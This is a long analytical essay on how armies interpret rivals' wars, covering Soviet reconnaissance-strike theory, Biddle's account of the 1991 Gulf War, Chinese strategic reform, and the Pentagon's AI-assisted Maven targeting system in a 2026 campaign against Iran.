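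Neither service wanted to depend on the other. The army would have needed an air force radar to aim its missiles, and the air force would have had to accept the job of aiming them. Both had tanks, helicopters and fighters to pay for first. Van Atta and colleagues conclude that the move from demonstration to working system largely failed. DARPA's own web page, *Assault Breaker*, is more flattering and credits the programme with laying the foundation for JSTARS, ATACMS and the Global Hawk drone. This is fair for JSTARS and ATACMS, but Van Atta and colleagues point out that drones were not part of the programme. DARPA had set out to show that the parts could work as one weapon, and no American unit had such a weapon before the Soviet Union collapsed.

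### What Soviet officers saw

From 1978 two Soviet military journals, *Zarubezhnoe voennoe obozrenie* ("Foreign Military Review") and *Voennyi vestnik* ("Military Herald"), published an unprecedented number of articles on Western sensors, guided weapons and automated command. That year, four years before AirLand Battle, Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might be close to a technological surprise, and particularly stressed deep strikes against the second echelon. By 1980 the General Staff's classified journal was discussing the doctrines that the new weapons might support, and its contributors worked out much of the logic of those doctrines from Western debates and NATO exercises. Adamsky finds that they drew three main conclusions: the new weapons could destroy the second echelon, a European war could stay non-nuclear for much longer, and conventional weapons could take over tasks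 that planners had reserved for nuclear ones.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, went further and argued that a *military-technical revolution* was under way, in which the new weapons would make armies' existing methods and organisation obsolete, as tanks and aircraft had done between the world wars and nuclear missiles in the 1950s. In May 1984 he wrote in the army newspaper *Red Star* that the destructive potential of conventional weapons would rise at least tenfold, making them nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction (quoted in Watts, 2011, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*). If Ogarkov was right, neither side would need to use nuclear weapons first. In 1983, while Soviet intelligence was running a programme called RYAN to look for signs of a Western nuclear first strike, the General Staff drew up its first concept of a war fought with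 conventional weapons alone.

The theory centred on the *reconnaissance-strike complex*, a single system of sensors, computers and long-range guided weapons. Soviet theorists reasoned that an army has little time to hit a moving target after finding it, so whoever finds it must be in direct contact with whoever fires. The system they usually described had an airborne radar, missiles carrying guided submunitions and automated command, and it closely resembled Assault Breaker. The first Soviet mention of such a system, a rather obscure one, dates from 1979. Soviet writers credited the idea to the US military, and a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a "foreign term", but American specialists who looked for the original found no equivalent in Western military vocabulary. Soviet analysts had studied separate American programmes and tests and inferred from them a complete design that the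 Pentagon did not yet have.

The Soviet Union responded with both *emulation* and offset. In the Zapad-83 manoeuvres, troops practised using their own reconnaissance-strike complexes and attacking the enemy's. The offset was the *operational manoeuvre group*, a reinforced armoured division that would break into NATO's rear early in a war, before the deep strikes could take effect, and attack the headquarters and guided weapons there. For both ideas, theorists went back to Tukhachevsky's deep battle, which Ogarkov had written about for the Soviet military encyclopaedia in 1976. The General Staff also began to take defence more seriously, because guided weapons would let a defender strike an approaching attacker, and from 1984 it held large exercises in defending whole regions.

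General V. I. Varennikov, who headed operations at the General Staff, judged that the 1984 manoeuvres had confirmed the theory's basic assumptions. The manoeuvres were weak evidence, because the officers who wrote the theory also designed them and, as on Salisbury Plain, nobody came under real fire.

### Right about the weapons, wrong about the pace

Soviet officers understood the importance of precision strike before the Americans did, even though the United States was building the weapons. Adamsky shows in *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, another chapter of the same book, that American intelligence had the evidence. The CIA translated a major Soviet book on the subject in 1974, and by the early 1980s its analysts could describe the reconnaissance-strike complex accurately. Yet an official forecast for the 1980s predicted that none of the new technologies,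 alone or combined, would revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. General William Odom was one of the few Americans who took the Soviet theory seriously as a theory, while most of the others read the same texts for information about particular weapons.

Ogarkov's tenfold figure has held up fairly well. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Pentagon advisory board estimated that guided munitions were twelve to twenty times as effective per target destroyed as unguided ones. His larger claim, that war would change, is still disputed. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, whom Watts cites, argues that nobody has identified a single revolution in conventional warfare since 1918.

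Soviet theorists misjudged how quickly both countries would field guided weapons and new sensors. They held that military science mattered more than technology, and they assumed that both sides would receive the new equipment at the same rate, so superiority would go to whoever grasped the concept sooner and applied it more widely. This belief suited a General Staff whose great strength was theory. In fact, the American services took 15 years or more to field weapons that DARPA had demonstrated in 1982, and Soviet industry never supplied its army in the quantities the theory required. The Soviet Union lagged in microelectronics and was trying to obtain Western technology both legally and by theft.

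An American working group led by the strategists Andrew Marshall and Charles Wolf later reported that Soviet writers assumed whole families of new weapons would come sooner or later and asked what would follow, without dwelling on any particular device's feasibility, cost or timing. This probably explains both their foresight and their error. They saw the larger change, which American analysts who considered one weapon at a time missed. But because they had put cost and timing aside, they could not say how near the change was or whether the Soviet Union could afford it.

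Ogarkov did see the economic problem. In the mid-1980s he wrote that the new weapons were not yet available in sufficient numbers, and he feared the army would keep its old methods. The General Staff's alarm about American technology also served its own interests, because it wanted a bigger budget and more military control over industrial priorities. It didn't get its way. Ogarkov had quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over the intervention in Afghanistan and over procurement, and he lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power the next year, wanted to spend less on the armed forces.

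In Afghanistan, Soviet troops rarely managed to link reconnaissance, command and fire as the theory demanded. But the war was a poor test, because Ogarkov's ideas concerned large armies in Europe, and Soviet forces held their first big exercise with the new complexes only in 1983. The economic evidence is stronger, since the General Staff's elaborate plan relied on weapons that Soviet factories could not make in quantity. As in 1941, the army lacked *adoption capacity*, but this time it was short of money, electronics and political support rather than understanding.

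### Whether the theory came first

The American programmes may have taught Soviet theorists very little. Adamsky himself writes that Soviet discussion of a new military revolution began in the mid-1970s, separately from any debate about Western doctrine and before AirLand Battle or Assault Breaker existed. Soviet theorists already divided the century into revolutions, so they were expecting another. When the Western programmes appeared, Soviet officers treated them as confirmation of what they had already concluded.

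The American doctrine of AirLand Battle borrowed so heavily from Soviet operational theory of the 1920s that the historian John Erickson joked about Tukhachevsky's copyright. When Soviet officers recognised the principles of deep battle in it, they were partly looking at their own ideas, so the resemblance was hardly independent proof that those ideas were right.

But the objection is stronger against the general theory than against the reconnaissance-strike complex. The term appeared soon after Assault Breaker began, its parts match those of the American programme, and Soviet writers themselves called it foreign. Even the general theory was less independent of the West than its dates suggest, because American aircraft had used guided bombs in the last years of the Vietnam War. Adamsky thinks that neither the older theory nor the study of NATO would have produced the final concept alone.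 This seems right. Soviet officers noticed the American programmes so early because they knew from the theory what to look for, but the theory also gave them little reason to ask whether the Americans would finish them.

Azar Gat, the historian who stressed British influence on German tanks, objects instead that the Soviets were not far ahead, because Western officers were devising AirLand Battle and Follow-on Forces Attack in the 1970s, while the Soviet theorists were writing. Adamsky accepts the dates but replies that Western officers saw the new weapons as a way to make existing forces more effective, and did not ask whether the forces themselves should change. James Tegnelia's 1985 article *Emerging Technology for Conventional Deterrence* fits Adamsky's description, since it presents both doctrines as ways to use the new technology to strengthen NATO's conventional defence.

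### The theory returns to Washington

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was the first American office to use the Soviet theory. Andrew Marshall ran the office, where about a dozen people compared American and Soviet strength over the long term. He believed that an American assessment should begin with the enemy's own calculations, and he read what Soviet officers wrote for one another instead of relying on intelligence summaries.

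In his foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, Marshall recalled that his office first used the theory to put pressure on the Soviets. They seemed so worried about American reconnaissance-strike complexes that his office concluded it would be useful to worry them more by investing further in such systems. Other Pentagon officials reasoned the same way in the early 1980s. If this reasoning led to more spending, some of what Soviet journals later reported as confirmation of the theory was a response to Soviet anxiety. Marshall does not say which programmes gained, so his account does not show how large the effect was.

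Washington became interested only later in whether the theory was true. In 1988 the working group under Marshall and Wolf reported that the Soviets had identified roughly the same important technologies as the Americans but had thought more systematically about their consequences. Marshall then asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to examine the theory. Work formally began in August 1991, and the assessment circulated in July 1992.

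Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution by four elements: new technology, new military systems built from it, new ways of operating and new organisations. He compared the present with earlier cases, including the railway and telegraph, the tank and aircraft carrier, and nuclear weapons, in which new technology alone had not been enough. By this standard, the United States was only at the beginning, roughly where armies had been with the tank in the early 1920s. He thought the Gulf War, which many people took as proof of the Soviet theory, had given only a glimpse of what might come.

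The assessment was a weak test of the Russian theorists' ideas. Marshall convened panels of experts, used very little classified information and hoped that the discussions would produce a shared vocabulary. He said the panels reached a consensus that the Russians were right. But Watts cites a memorandum showing that Marshall had reached this conclusion by 1987, so the agreement of experts he had gathered is not strong evidence. Krepinevich was more careful, writing that Americans had to think the matter through for themselves before deciding how many of the Russian premises to accept. The assessment was more useful for its practical questions to the Pentagon's leaders, such as how to protect the careers of innovative officers and how to buy new equipment in small numbers for experiments.

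In 1993 Marshall began to speak of a "revolution in military affairs", another Soviet phrase, because he thought the older name made people think only of technology. The idea spread quickly, and *Military Innovation and the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004) counts at least five Pentagon task forces on it by 1994. Tomes also finds that there was much more talk of a revolution than change in how the services organised themselves or planned to fight.

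Marshall thought so too. In 2008 he said that, by analogy with the years between the world wars, the American military had still not reached 1930. The next year some participants in a workshop that his office sponsored disagreed, pointing out that about 65 per cent of the munitions American aircraft used over Iraq in 2003 were guided. Marshall considered this the wrong measure, because the United States had used its guided weapons only against much weaker enemies, and mostly to do familiar jobs more efficiently. In his view, nobody could know what the full revolution would look like until American forces had reorganised to fight an opponent with large numbers of guided weapons and the sensors to aim them.

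## Explaining a rival's victory: the 1991 Gulf War

Soviet officers had to forecast what precision strike would do in a war, but after the 1991 Gulf War other armies had a result to study. That January, the United States and its allies, known as the Coalition, used guided bombs, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft in quantity against Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait the previous August. They bombed for nearly six weeks. On 24 February they attacked on the ground, and they drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours.

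The Coalition clearly won the 1991 Gulf War, but it was hard to say why. It had newer weapons, better soldiers and control of the air, and Iraq made one mistake after another. An army that wants to copy such a victory has to know which of these advantages mattered, and the war alone does not show that. Similarly, the fall of Port Arthur did not show how much the Japanese owed to their spirit and how much to their siege guns.

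### A result nobody forecast

Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) is the most thorough attempt to separate them. It begins with the Coalition's losses. Of 795,000 troops, 240 died in the fighting, fewer than one in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France in 1939–40.

Many scholars and officials had tried to predict the Coalition's losses, and every published forecast was far too high. The best was wrong by a factor of three and the next best by a factor of six, while most were wrong by a factor of more than ten. Some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high. The forecasters had expected the Coalition to win, and some had even used Israel's 1967 triumph as their model, but they had not expected Coalition losses to be so low. Biddle therefore looks for causes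 that could produce an unprecedented result, which rules out any that had been just as strong in earlier wars.

### What the usual explanations predict

Most people credited the victory to Western technology. On this view, aircraft with stealth and guided weapons destroyed the Iraqi army's equipment or broke its will to fight before the ground attack began, so Coalition soldiers saw little close combat. Some writers gave more credit to the American M1A1 tank, whose thermal sights detect a vehicle's heat through darkness and dust, and whose gun outranged anything the Iraqis had. Others credited the "left hook", a sweep through the desert around the end of the Iraqi line.

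The rival school thought the Iraqis lost because they were outnumbered, badly led and unwilling to fight. The political scientist John Mueller wrote that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up."

Biddle tests each explanation by asking what else should have happened if it were true. If bombing had already defeated the Iraqi army, few of its tanks should have been left to fight, but about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. The Iraqis lost on average 48 per cent of their tanks to air attack, while the Republican Guard, their best troops, lost less than 24 per cent. Many crews at the border surrendered at once, but the Guard and some regular armoured divisions moved at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles into the path of the main American attack and fought.

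These 1,200 vehicles are Biddle's lowest estimate of the resistance. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks knocked out about 300 Israeli ones. At the same rate, the Iraqis should have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles, but they destroyed about 40. The comparison is rough, but much of the puzzle depends on which estimate one accepts, because a fourfold shortfall is much easier to explain than a tenfold one. The bombing had already helped the Coalition by reducing the number of Iraqis who fought.

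If the M1A1 tank explained the low losses, troops without it should have suffered more. The two US Marine divisions fought mostly in M60A1s, a 1960s design without thermal sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did, both in number and as a share of their strength. Thousands of thinly armoured American and British troop carriers also fought at close range with few losses. In California's Mojave Desert, US Army units train against a resident force that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s, the best tanks the Iraqis had. That force is highly practised and nearly always beats visiting units equipped with the M1A1.

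The left hook explains less of the victory than it seems to, because the Republican Guard had turned to face it. The decisive battles were frontal attacks on prepared positions from the direction the Iraqis expected, and the Marines attacked head-on as well. The wartime American estimate of 547,000 Iraqi troops was much too high, and a later survey for the US Air Force put the number at 200,000 to 220,000. But the Iraqis were not always outnumbered in the decisive battles. At Medina Ridge, a Guard brigade defended a narrow front against an American brigade of about its own size, and the Americans destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without losing a man.

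The remaining explanation is Iraqi incompetence, which Biddle accepts was real and necessary to the result but argues was not enough to produce it. The Israelis in 1967, the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in the Falklands all had a large advantage in skill, yet their loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's. Biddle admits that nobody has measured these gaps in skill, so his claim that the gap in 1991 was no wider rests on judgement.

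### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's own explanation is that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. New weapons let a skilled attacker punish mistakes far more severely than before, but gave much less advantage against a defender who made few. He illustrates this with the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February and named after a nearby line on the map. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reconstructed the battle with DARPA and the army by surveying the ground, interviewing participants and recording each vehicle's movements minute by minute.

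Late that afternoon, in a sandstorm, three troops of the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment came upon a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna division. The Americans had orders to find the enemy for the heavier forces behind them. Captain H. R. McMaster's troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, attacked immediately and in about 40 minutes hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the three troops had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew.

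The Iraqis fought back. American crews heard bullets striking their vehicles, Iraqi infantry let tanks pass and fired rockets at them from behind, and after dark the Iraqis counter-attacked in several waves. But they had made basic errors before the Americans arrived. Western crews dig their tanks into the ground, whereas the Guard had left theirs on the surface and piled sand around them. The sand could not stop a tank shell, and on a flat desert the piles showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqis had a few observation posts ahead of their main line, but the Americans evidently destroyed them before they could send a message, and no Iraqi commander took their silence as a warning. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

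The air campaign made this lack of warning more harmful to the Iraqis. Weeks of bombing had taught the crews that aircraft targeted vehicles, so many of them stayed out of their tanks and ran for air-raid shelters when the first shells landed. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire. Aircraft therefore helped win the battle even though they had directly destroyed few of the Iraqi tanks. Biddle thinks the same thing happened in front of the Marines, which would explain how old M60A1s did so well. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty. Biddle concedes that some crews had probably deserted, so the figure partly supports the view that the Iraqis were unwilling to fight.

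### Fighting the battle again

The analysts then reran 73 Easting in Janus, an army combat simulation, changing one or two conditions at a time. The simulated Iraqis could dig in properly, get warning of the attack, or both. The simulated Americans could lose their thermal sights, their control of the air, or the tight formation in which they had arrived. Biddle reports these losses:

| What the analysts changed | American vehicles lost |
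|---|---|
| Nothing: the battle roughly as it happened | 2 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | almost 50 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| The Iraqis get warning but stay behind heaps of sand | about 2 |
| The Iraqis get warning but stay behind heaps of sand, and the Americans have no thermal sights | 39 |
| The Iraqis make both errors, and the Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
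| The Iraqis make both errors, and the Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| The Iraqis make both errors, and the Americans arrive strung out over 30 km | more than 25 |

The three troops had 68 armoured vehicles, so losing almost 50 would have destroyed most of their force. Correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors barely helped the Iraqis, but correcting both changed the battle completely. Thermal sights saved the Americans 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both errors and 37 when the Iraqis had warning. If the advantages were additive, the sights would have saved the same number in both cases.

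The jump happens because a tank in a well-dug position sits at the bottom of a ramp with only the commander's hatch above ground, and drives up to fire when he sees a target. Even an American gunner who can see through a sandstorm cannot see the tank until he is close enough for the Iraqi commander to see him too.

The figure of almost 50 assumes that Iraqi crews shoot, manoeuvre and maintain their tanks as well as Americans do, because Janus gives every crew American standards unless the analyst changes this. The run therefore does not show that better holes and a few alert lookouts would have saved the real brigade. The figure also depends on the ramp. When the US Army ran its own version, with Iraqi tanks dug in only up to the turret, the results were much closer to those in which the Iraqis still made one error. The reruns support Biddle's idea that the causes interacted, but the exact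 losses are less reliable, and only the first row can be compared with a real battle.

### Objections

Four analysts challenged Biddle in *International Security* in 1997, and he answered them point by point. Daryl Press thought either American skill or American technology would have been enough on its own to produce the result. At the Burqan oil field in Kuwait, Marines with old equipment had beaten off an Iraqi counter-attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi shells fired at short range had failed to pierce the armour of M1A1 tanks, which suggested that technology was also enough.

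Biddle (1997) replies in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the Iraqis were attacking at Burqan, and that defenders had often repelled attacks with few losses. The Coalition, by contrast, repeatedly attacked prepared positions with almost no losses. At Wadi al Batin, 76 Iraqi T-72s firing at point-blank range scored only four to eleven hits on tanks in the open, so the defence was hardly skilled. Even so, the Iraqis knocked out four M1A1s there. Skilled defenders try to hit a tank's thinner sides and rear, and American commanders train their own men to do so.

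Press and Biddle also asked different questions. Press wanted to explain why the war was one-sided, and he counted the 1967 Arab-Israeli war as the same kind of outcome, while Biddle wanted to explain why the Coalition's loss rate was a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Either skill or technology alone would very probably have given the Coalition a comfortable victory, and Biddle needs both only to explain why its losses were so small.

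Thomas Keaney, and Thomas Mahnken writing with Barry Watts, argued that bombing had paralysed the Iraqi army, and they accused Biddle of resting his case on a computer model of one short battle. Biddle replied that the simulation took up only about eight of his forty pages, and that other battles along the Guard's front of more than 80 kilometres ended in much the same way. He also disputed that bombing had caused the Iraqis' clumsiness, since they were hardly more proficient in their war with Iran in the 1980s, when they faced almost no threat from the air.

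Biddle's argument is convincing on Iraqi skill but less convincing on how much the bombing contributed. The whole ground war came after weeks of air attack, so there is no battle without prior bombing to compare it with. Biddle's only test of how the war would have gone without control of the air is a simulation.

Neither side in this exchange examined how long the Coalition had to prepare. In an earlier dissent, *Lessons of the Gulf War*, written in April 1991, two months after the ceasefire, Rochlin and Demchak (1991) argued that the weapons worked because Iraq had left the Coalition alone for six months. American technicians used that time to map the ground for cruise missiles and to help helicopter pilots adapt to night goggles that had caused crashes over flat sand. The army stripped units in Germany and the United States of parts and specialists. The M1 tank reportedly reached 90 per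 cent reliability, though three years earlier the army had said it could not train enough skilled mechanics for its M1s in Europe. A raid by a dozen F-16s could need up to eight electronic warfare aircraft for protection.

Rochlin and Demchak wrote before the detailed records appeared, and they thought the Americans would probably have won with fewer and simpler weapons. Their point about time still holds and is consistent with Biddle's account. It adds a condition that an army copying the American equipment could easily overlook, and that condition matters because a future enemy might not wait.

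### How the Gulf War reached Chinese strategy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, began to study the war within days of its end. It had fought no major war since invading Vietnam in 1979, so it had to learn about modern combat from other countries' wars. *Chinese Lessons from Other Peoples' Wars* (Scobell, Lai and Kamphausen, 2011), a US Army War College volume, explains that Chinese analysts must praise their own army's past. As of 2011, none had published a critical study of the 1979 war. They can write much more frankly about foreign wars, so their studies of those wars give outsiders a better idea of what they think makes an army succeed or fail.

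The PLA sets its overall strategy in documents called strategic guidelines. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, counts nine since 1949 and judges that only those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 changed how the PLA meant to fight. He argues that such a change happens only when a recent foreign war has revealed a new way of fighting that the PLA is not ready for, and the party's leaders agree on policy and on who is in charge. The leaders trust senior officers to rewrite the strategy only under these conditions.

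Fravel's earlier example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Chinese strategy was then Mao Zedong's "luring the enemy in deep", which meant giving up ground to a Soviet invasion and wearing it down. General Su Yu argued from 1974 that modern armour was too fast and too lethal for this to work, and that the PLA had to hold fixed positions near the border. He pointed out that soldiers could no longer stop tanks by throwing grenades through their sight openings. Yet the PLA adopted a forward defence only in the autumn of 1980, after Deng Xiaoping had won the struggle to succeed Mao. Fravel concedes that few Chinese documents from the 1970s are available. The PLA's research institutes were also just resuming work in 1973, so some of the delay may have come from ordinary disorganisation.

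The same sequence followed the Gulf War, but much faster. In March 1991 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, ordered an army-wide study. The commission's members concluded that high technology had changed warfare, that China would probably face this kind of war and that it was badly unprepared. The General Staff told the commission that the PLA should use the lessons of the war to rethink its strategy. But the leadership had been divided since the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Economic conservatives blamed Deng's reforms for the protests, and the army spent its energy on political loyalty campaigns and on investigating its own officers.

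Deng won the argument over reform in the summer of 1992, and in October a party congress confirmed his victory and appointed a new commission. The commission's generals held a two-day meeting on strategy in early December. On 13 January 1993 Jiang Zemin, the party leader and the commission's chairman, announced the new guideline, under which the PLA would prepare to win "local wars under modern, especially high-technology conditions". This meant limited wars on China's borders and coasts in which both sides used advanced weapons.

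The timing fits Fravel's condition well, though the gap was less than two years, and even an army with a united leadership could take that long to choose a new strategy. Sherman Lai's *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (2016) also traces the guideline to the leadership struggle but gives Jiang a more personal motive. Jiang had never served in the army, had just won Deng's backing and needed a strategy of his own to strengthen his command.

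Lai also puts more weight on Taiwan. He describes the guideline as a response to an imminent threat that the island would declare independence, whereas Fravel stresses that Chinese leaders thought their surroundings safer than at any time since 1949. Jiang's speech contains support for both, since he called the regional environment the best ever and named preventing Taiwanese independence as the focus of military preparation. Taiwan explains where the PLA expected to fight, but the Gulf War better explains how it planned to fight, because the previous guideline, from December 1988, had already shifted the focus to local wars without describing how to fight them.

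Some Chinese officers and researchers used the war to support arguments they were already making. General Liu Huaqing, who oversaw the PLA's equipment, had proposed in 1975 that China build an aircraft carrier, and in 1989 he had started talks to buy modern Soviet fighters. After the war he said that earlier thinking had been correct but that the situation was new. A few Chinese researchers had studied air power since the mid-1980s against an official doctrine that neglected it, and the Coalition's bombing made others willing to listen to them. German officers had used reports from Spain in the same way, and much of what each group argued was sound.

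The generals planned both to copy the Americans and to find ways around them. Zhang Wannian, the chief of the General Staff, wanted "fists" (mobile air, naval and missile units that could reach a crisis quickly) and "assassin's maces" (advanced weapons that could subdue a stronger enemy). The fists were closer to *emulation* and the maces to *offset*.

### Did the PLA learn about technology and forget about skill?

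The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) uses Biddle's argument to criticize the lessons the PLA drew from the war. The article concedes that Chinese documents mention the quality of soldiers, but argues that their main lesson is that the services must operate together with advanced technology. In its view, the PLA overlooked the role of superior training in the victory.

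The charge is largely accurate about how Chinese officers explained the war. Liu called new technology an increasingly decisive factor in victory. Dean Cheng's chapter on Iraq in Scobell and colleagues' volume lists the lessons in the PLA's encyclopaedia, which cover control of the electromagnetic spectrum, air attack, deception and coordinated deep strikes, fortifications and minefields, and supplies for high-technology weapons, but not training. Other Chinese writers emphasised the satellites that carried American data, and guided munitions, which they credited with 40 per cent of the important targets destroyed though they made up only 8 per cent of the weapons used. Air defence specialists blamed Iraq's reliance on imported Soviet equipment that the Americans knew well.

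Jiang himself looked beyond technology in June 1991, when he said Iraq had lost partly because its will collapsed and because it was the invader. Neither reason concerned competence, and Chinese writers seem to have paid little attention to the sand heaps and the missing warnings.

They also settled on an explanation before the best evidence existed. The PLA began its study in March 1991, but the reconstruction of 73 Easting didn't appear until 1992 and the air force's survey until 1993. According to Biddle, Western writers proposed both of the usual explanations within a few months of the ceasefire and changed them little when better information arrived.

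The PLA's actions fit the charge less well. One aim of its 1993 strategy was to improve its personnel. The General Staff issued a new training programme for the whole army in 1995 and another in 2001, with stricter standards for judging results. Two rounds of cuts, in 1997 and 2003, removed 700,000 people, most heavily from the ground forces, to make the rest more effective. In 1999 the PLA rewrote its doctrine around joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and missile troops fight to a single plan. Fighting this way is itself a difficult skill. But the PLA invested in people mainly so that they could run complicated operations with modern equipment, whereas the Iraqis at 73 Easting had failed at simpler things.

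An army can write down a lesson without learning it. Scobell and colleagues hold that an army has learned a lesson only when it has changed its organisation or doctrine to match, and they note that outsiders have to guess at much of this from scattered Chinese publications. Fravel measures change by how ambitious a strategy is, and he leaves open whether the reforms succeeded. In December 2013, twenty years after Jiang's speech, Xi Jinping said that the problems of joint command had still not been fundamentally solved. In 2015 he began a much larger reorganisation to address them.

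Chinese analysts have explained defeats in later wars by the peculiarities of the loser. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, some PLA writers noticed that the Iraqis had wasted three months in which they could have fortified their cities, laid mines and dug tunnels. They blamed this largely on Saddam Hussein, whose dictatorship had divided the country and who had not expected an invasion. They may have been right, but like British talk of the Spanish temperament in the 1930s, this explanation gives officers no reason to ask whether their own units would prepare any better.

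Chinese analysts may also have misread the 1999 Kosovo war, in which NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks until the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, gave up the province. PLA leaders took the war as proof that information technology had become central to warfare. Kosovo and the 2003 invasion of Iraq led them to revise the guideline in 2004 to cover "informationized" local wars. Scobell and colleagues warn that Chinese analysts may have concluded that bombing alone had beaten Milosevic, overlooking the ground invasion that NATO was considering when he gave way. Fravel notes another lesson for a country that feared air attack, which was that simple, inexpensive measures such as camouflaging tanks had made guided weapons less effective.

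### How the winner read its own victory

The United States had far better information about the war than China did, and most of its officials reached a similar conclusion. The historian Carter Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, writes that most observers thought technology was decisive. Admiral Bill Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that new technology had made victory inevitable and small losses likely. Several analysts pointed out that the ground offensive had also mattered, but planners gave it little attention after the war.

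Biddle used the same facts to give the opposite advice. He argued that guided weapons would help the United States most against unskilled enemies, whom it could already beat, and much less against skilled ones. He warned the Pentagon not to buy new equipment with money meant for training, because losing skill would hurt American forces more than having less advanced weapons. He also warned against sizing future forces by the Gulf War, since they might be too small to fight a competent enemy and larger than needed to fight another Iraq.

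But the Pentagon built its plans around the revolution in military affairs, an idea that Andrew Marshall's office had taken from Soviet theory. Malkasian traces the idea through Donald Rumsfeld's 2001 defence review and a large exercise the next year that tested the new concepts. He thinks it made officials underrate terrorism and insurgency, the kinds of war the United States then fought for most of two decades. The strategist Lawrence Freedman had warned in 1998 that weaker enemies would avoid decisive battle and try instead to inflict pain and gain time.

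Americans also came to expect wars with few deaths. Some PLA writers saw Washington's wish to limit casualties as its weak point and thought Iraq should have tried to kill more Americans in 2003. Scobell and colleagues suggest that this may be another wrong lesson, since the United States kept fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan despite its losses, and its tolerance for casualties depended on what was at stake.

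Rochlin and Demchak predicted in 1991 that future opponents would look for ways to counter or offset American advantages instead of confronting them directly. China and Russia did so, building air defences and long-range missiles to keep American aircraft and ships at a distance. According to Malkasian, most experts now judge these strong enough to defeat an air campaign like the one in 1991, and the US military accepts that it can no longer count on controlling the air as it did over Iraq.

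## What armies conclude from AI used in war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel opened an air and missile campaign against Iran, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The first attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and the campaign lasted 38 days. During the campaign, American commanders said that AI was helping them to fight faster. Foreign officers had argued for decades about what guided bombs did in the 1991 Gulf War. They now had another American air campaign to explain, and this time much of the equipment they had to assess was software on classified networks.

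### What outsiders could see of Maven

The software was the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were filming more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user goes from a picture to a strike:

1. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video, and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target.
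2. An analyst checks the label, and Maven shows the target on a map with other intelligence. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding the system from 179 sources.
3. The software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit the target, by distance, fuel and time.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let users question all this material in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

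American officials supplied most of the public numbers. Central Command said its forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operation and more than 2,000 by 5 March, when Bloomberg published *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Six days later Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, put the total above 5,500. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he said AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions, but he did not name the tools. In May Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that the operation had used Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days".

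Stanley did not say how many of those targets Maven had found, so his remark is easy to overinterpret. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Cooper's comparison suggests a smaller increase. He called the operation nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American forces carried out without such software. Better weapons or more aircraft could account for some of that increase.

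Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent in a month, and that users at one point got through about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) a day. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of the results in Iran. The best-known evidence of efficiency comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion. Like the manoeuvres on Salisbury Plain, those exercises were a better test of speed than of what happens when an enemy is really trying to hide.

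The Pentagon has published no error rate for the Iran campaign. Military Times cites older Pentagon data, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026. A Central Command spokesman, quoted in a Bloomberg story that Jewish World Review reprinted, said AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He gave no figures for how long a check took or how many suggestions the analysts rejected.

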